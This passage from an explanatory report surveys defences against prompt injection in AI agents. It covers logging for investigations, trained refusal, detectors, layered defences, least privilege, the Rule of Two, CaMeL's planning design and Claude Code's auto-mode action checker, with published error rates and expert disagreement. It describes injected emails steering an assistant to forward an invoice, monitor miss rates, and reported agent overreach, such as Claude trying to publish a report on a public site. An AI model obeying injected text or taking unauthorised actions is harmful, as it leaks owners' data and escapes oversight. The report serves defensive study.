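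Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on these cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the cases to expose this weakness. In a separate test with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. AttriGuard can therefore be a useful defence even if its alarms are poor evidence of what happened. An alarm in the log means that outside text probably affected the call, but an investigator has to read the user's request to judge whether the text was allowed to affect it.

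### Missing records and limited access

All of these tests need the original text the agent received. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, points out that an agent may have followed a prompt on someone else's web page that has since changed or disappeared. A log with only the page's address would then be of little use, so the operator has to save the text itself.

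Logs may also disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An owner who finds the invoice weeks later may therefore be too late to retrieve them. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. These agreements protect confidential data, but a firm that has one and keeps no logs of its own may be unable to investigate at all.

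The provider may also update or withdraw the model between the incident and the rerun, perhaps without announcing it. If the new version ignores the stranger's email, that is weak evidence that the old one did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, dated record that links an action to the exact model, settings and documents behind it, but there is no standard way to do this yet.

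Investigators' conclusions also depend on how much access they have to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the invented example of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider can inspect the training data and trace the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant can check its logs and rule out some causes, but cannot see inside the model. A regulator can only test the assistant from outside, and by then the provider has updated it. The regulator can show that clients received harmful advice, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in something it had read.

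Those who do have access may not want to share what they find. Trout and colleagues note that companies sometimes bury an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and recommend that insurers ask for a structured report before settling a major claim.

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically, and their providers have to keep the logs. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, and an organisation that uses such a system must tell both the provider and the authorities if it identifies one. The Act takes effect in stages, so operators have to check whether these duties already apply to their systems. An assistant that summarises a small firm's mail would not normally count as high-risk.

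Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the accompanying code of practice in spring 2025. The draft committed signatories to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but did not explain how to carry out the analysis or what evidence to base it on.

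## What operators do when behaviour cannot be assumed

An operator can make an agent less likely to obey injected text, or limit what happens when it does. If the supplier of the email assistant trains it to ignore instructions from strangers, the assistant will try to forward the invoice less often. If the mail server accepts only recipients from the owner's address book, the invoice stays in the firm even when the assistant tries to forward it. Most large products now do some of both. AI companies and security researchers disagree about how far an operator can rely on the judgement of a model, either the agent itself or a second model monitoring it.

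### Making the model less likely to obey

Training seems to stop most attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), attackers mostly try to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and most of these attempts fail because the model refuses. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had given its Atlas browser a newly trained model, after its own automated attacker found a new class of injections.

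Training adds no steps when the agent runs, but usually only the model's maker can do it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) adds that the maker has to repeat it for every new base model. Training also leaves gaps. OpenAI heard about Zenity's two attacks on Atlas about three weeks after it announced the new model, and both were still unpatched in August.

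Developers can also mark outside text, for example by putting symbols around it, and tell the model to treat everything marked as data. Or they can pass the text through a detector, usually a smaller model trained on known injections. OpenAI finds that such detectors usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on employees. Spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an injected email that worked on ChatGPT in half of their tests.

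Yu and colleagues avoid having to detect injections where they can. If the agent needs an email address, their system extracts only text in the format of an address and discards the rest of the tool result. This doesn't work when the agent needs the whole text, as it does to summarise an email, so they show the text to the model separately and check whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, they remove the passage responsible. The two methods together kept the attack success rate below 1% on three open models, with moderate task completion, but they were tested only against fixed attacks. The second method might well catch the stranger's request for the invoice, but it would miss a request to leave out the bank's warning, because that wouldn't trigger a tool call.

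An operator might try to fill such gaps by adding defences. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 defences in 66 combinations, including an agent with no defences. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tailored attacks were written for each combination.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Time per task |
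|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | 14% to 44% | 15 seconds |
| Markers around outside text, and only the tools the task needs | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 23 seconds |
| Check on each tool call, and removal of command-like text | 50% | 0% | 11% | 935 seconds |
| Four defences: markers, two text cleaners and a check on tool calls | 5% | 0% | 8% | 11 seconds |

The agents in the last two rows did best against the fixed attacks. But the agent with four defences finished only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, and it resisted tailored attacks no better than the agent with two. On two other models, it finished about half of the tasks.

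Most of the agent's failures came from defences interfering with one another. In one task, the user wanted the title "Help me" added to a document. One defence put markers in the title, which made it long enough for a second defence to inspect. The second defence misclassified "Help" as an injected command and deleted it, so the agent wrote "me". A low attack success rate may therefore only mean that the agent has stopped working, so operators should also measure how much work it completes.

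### Limiting what an injected agent can do

The best combination in the table includes a limit that doesn't depend on spotting an attack. Before the agent reads anything, it loses the tools its task doesn't need. For the morning summary, the email assistant would keep the tools for reading mail, looking up addresses and sending, and lose those for forwarding, deleting and saving notes. Giving a program only the access its task requires is called least privilege.

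OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) suggests identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before someone or something else has to decide. The reduced assistant could still do something fairly bad, which is to paste the invoice into an ordinary email and send it to anyone. If the mail server accepts only Maria as a recipient, the worst outcome is a misleading summary, or one that tells Maria something she shouldn't know.

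Operators can't express every limit as a permission. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The payment system allows both the supplier and the amount, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI's solution is to require separate approval for any new commitment.

Approval works only if people read what they are approving. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of the approved requests are surely harmless, but people also stop reading when a program asks them dozens of times a day. Operators can ask less often and show more each time. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the reviewer an action's effect and destination. When software in ChatGPT detects that information from a conversation is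 about to go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. A similar request would have shown the chat history that Cursor's confirmation box hid in the WhatsApp attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change things or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The table applies the rule to the email assistant.

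| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Cost to the owner | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | No summaries of enquiries from new customers | A trusted sender's account could be hijacked |
| B: private data | It has no access to the real mailbox | It can't do the job | Very little |
| C: actions | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the owner approves the message | Some delay | A distorted summary, or a careless approval |

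The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but covers more, because property C includes any change to a system. It would have applied to Park's example of the support ticket that makes an agent encrypt customers' data.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against false information in its replies. An agent that reads only trusted text can satisfy the rule and still delete a production database. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a further objection from Ariel Fogel, who works for a security vendor and contributes to OWASP, a project that publishes security guidance. Fogel thinks the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

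### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads any untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model first writes a list of allowed tool calls. An injection can't add a call to the list, but it can change the contents of a listed call. In the paper's example, text hidden in a calendar can alter the email that the agent sends to the user's boss.

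CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts as a planning model, a quarantined model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. An email assistant built this way would handle the owner's request as follows.

1. The planning model reads the owner's request and none of the mail. It writes a short program: fetch the new messages, summarise them with the urgent ones first, look up Maria's address, send her the summary and show it to the owner.
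2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the twelve messages. The planning model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the address book and that the summary came from twelve messages, one of them from a stranger.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the address and the summary against rules the developer has written. An address from the owner's address book passes, while one from a stranger's message does not.

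However persuasive the stranger's message is, it can't make this assistant forward the invoice, because the program has no line that forwards anything and the only model that reads the message has no tools. The guarantee comes from the interpreter, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

It depends on the interpreter and the rules being right. Garby and Gordon (2026) warn in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it is easy to make errors in tracking data at the edges of such a system, and that exceptions developers add on purpose are hard to audit. The email assistant would need at least one exception, because its summary contains private mail from clients and the bank, and a strict rule might stop the summary from reaching Maria.

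CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate. The quarantined model can still follow the stranger's instructions to put a sales offer first or leave out the bank's warning. The planning model can misinterpret the owner's request and write the wrong program even when there is no attacker.

The largest drawback is in tasks where the agent must read something before it can know what to do. If the owner says "do whatever Maria asks for in her email", the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to see the email. AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks that researchers often use to test these defences, includes a similar request to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them.

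Published measurements differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. When Chen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo tasks, no attack succeeded, but it completed 30% of harmless tasks, compared with 80% for an undefended agent. It also used almost five times as many tokens. With only 40 harmless runs, CaMeL's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

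The perfect security score in that test also doesn't show whether CaMeL could tell an authorised message from an unauthorised one. In 240 runs under attack, CaMeL never made a call that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file, so it had no way to leak anything. The undefended agent made such calls in about half of its runs, often because the user had asked for them.

The rules themselves may explain part of the disagreement. Garby and Gordon found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so a banking figure measured without the checks would be about twice as high. Their own agent, built on similar principles, always keeps its checks on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. If that result holds outside banking, much of CaMeL's drop in completed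 tasks comes from its particular design and not from tracking data.

### Checking the action itself

A coding agent often can't plan ahead because its next step depends on an error message that hasn't appeared yet. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent choose its steps freely and has another model check the risky ones before they run. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output.

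Anthropic describes two layers of defence. The first is a probe that scans each tool result and adds a warning for the agent if the text looks like an injection. The second checks the agent's actions, except harmless ones such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A quick filter, which leans towards blocking, screens each remaining action. If it flags one, the model reasons about the case at length and makes the final decision. A blocked agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

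The check works without identifying the cause of an action. Suppose the email assistant had such a check and proposed to send an invoice to an outsider when the owner had asked only for a summary and a copy to Maria. The action would be unauthorised whether the assistant had obeyed a stranger, confused two contacts or tried to be helpful. In a real case Anthropic describes from its own staff's work, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, and the same reason for blocking it would have applied if a web page had suggested the site.

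Like AttriGuard, such a check would not detect that the summary left out the bank's warning. It might also let through a false address for Maria, because it has no access to the message that supplied the address.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for the complete check.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
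|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Complete check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic chose to miss more dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That is reasonable for a tool that people would otherwise switch off, since a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission prompts disabled. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

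People who review an agent's permission requests often fail to refuse dangerous commands. For a coding study in its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

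Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so a distracted reviewer adds almost nothing to auto mode. The study doesn't show how an attentive reviewer would do. The testers were also working in a test environment, and they might have taken more care on their own projects.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

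The prompt injection results are weaker evidence about auto mode. No attack succeeded against it in the outside test, but Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without any safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

### Who sets the limits

The owner of a small firm can't retrain a model or rewrite an interpreter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, divides the work of securing agents among several parties. The table applies that division to the email assistant.

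| Party | Responsibility in the brief | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Defend the model against injection and anticipate how others will use it | Train the model to ignore strangers' instructions |
| Deployer | Restrict access, isolate the agent, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep logs | The supplier limits recipients and saves what the assistant read |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply components that others can integrate | The maker of the mail connector offers a version that can only read |
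| Outside services | Possibly detect the limits of an agent's authority | A bank recognises that an agent may view an account but not pay from it |
| User | Decide what to use the agent for, and grant or withdraw permissions | The owner decides whether it may send mail at all |

The Frontier Model Forum recommends enforcing limits outside the model's reasoning, where no text in the context can override them, because methods of detecting injections are still immature. It treats classifiers as a useful addition to these limits. It also asks whether approval requests create only an illusion of oversight when people click through them.

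Sharing responsibility this way makes sense because each party controls different parts of the system, but it leaves the owner responsible for permissions whose risks the supplier understands much better. OpenAI's guide for large organisations says whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. A supplier that sells to small firms could help by disabling messages to strangers by default.

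### Whether the problem is under control

At a public event in July 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic said of Claude Code that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu added that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks, including injection and data theft. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar later wrote that the August announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The announcement is more careful, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

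Willison, who reported both remarks, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But Willison also pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, doubted that any version could stop certain attacks, and asked for more independent confirmation. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a limit that works even if every model involved is fooled.

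Fogel raises a more basic objection, similar to David C's, that nothing inside a language model reliably separates instructions from outside text. Fogel therefore calls prompt injection an unresolved problem and wants operators to focus on containing agents that have already been injected.

OpenAI's position is closer to Willison's than to Wu's. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In the same statement, which Gizmodo quotes at more length, it was optimistic that responding rapidly to new attacks could keep reducing the real-world risk. OpenAI's August 2026 guide calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and says that a model's advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The company still uses such checks. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*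 (2026), published on 29 September, describes always-on agents that go through a separate check before they act.

Wu and Fogel disagree less than they seem to, because they are addressing different questions. Wu compared auto mode with the average reviewer, and Anthropic has good evidence for that comparison. Fogel wants a guarantee, which no classifier can give. They still disagree about whether a low failure rate is enough to give an unsupervised agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send things out. For routine work on code that the user can restore, it probably is. For payments or customer records, an operator should also have a limit that doesn't depend on a model.

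Larger independent tests could reduce Willison's doubts. To claim with 95% confidence that attacks would succeed in fewer than one scenario in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 varied scenarios without a successful attack. The August test had 72. Testers would also have to design the attacks for the current version of the product. Willison predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, but a year without one would be weak evidence of safety, because a victim may never notice a theft.

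A system that enforces authority could answer Fogel's argument, which no attack success rate would do. CaMeL already enforces authority in part, so the evidence to look for is a similar design that completes about as much work as an ordinary agent on many kinds of task.

Wunderwuzzi's attack on auto mode was a single counterexample, and it did not change Anthropic's mind. Two months later, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. A confirmed theft from a real user, or a high success rate in a test with attackers who adapt, would be harder to dismiss. Anthropic could also learn more from its own records. It graded the harmful actions in flagged sessions by severity and by whether the user had asked for them, but did not report how many resulted from text that an outsider wrote.
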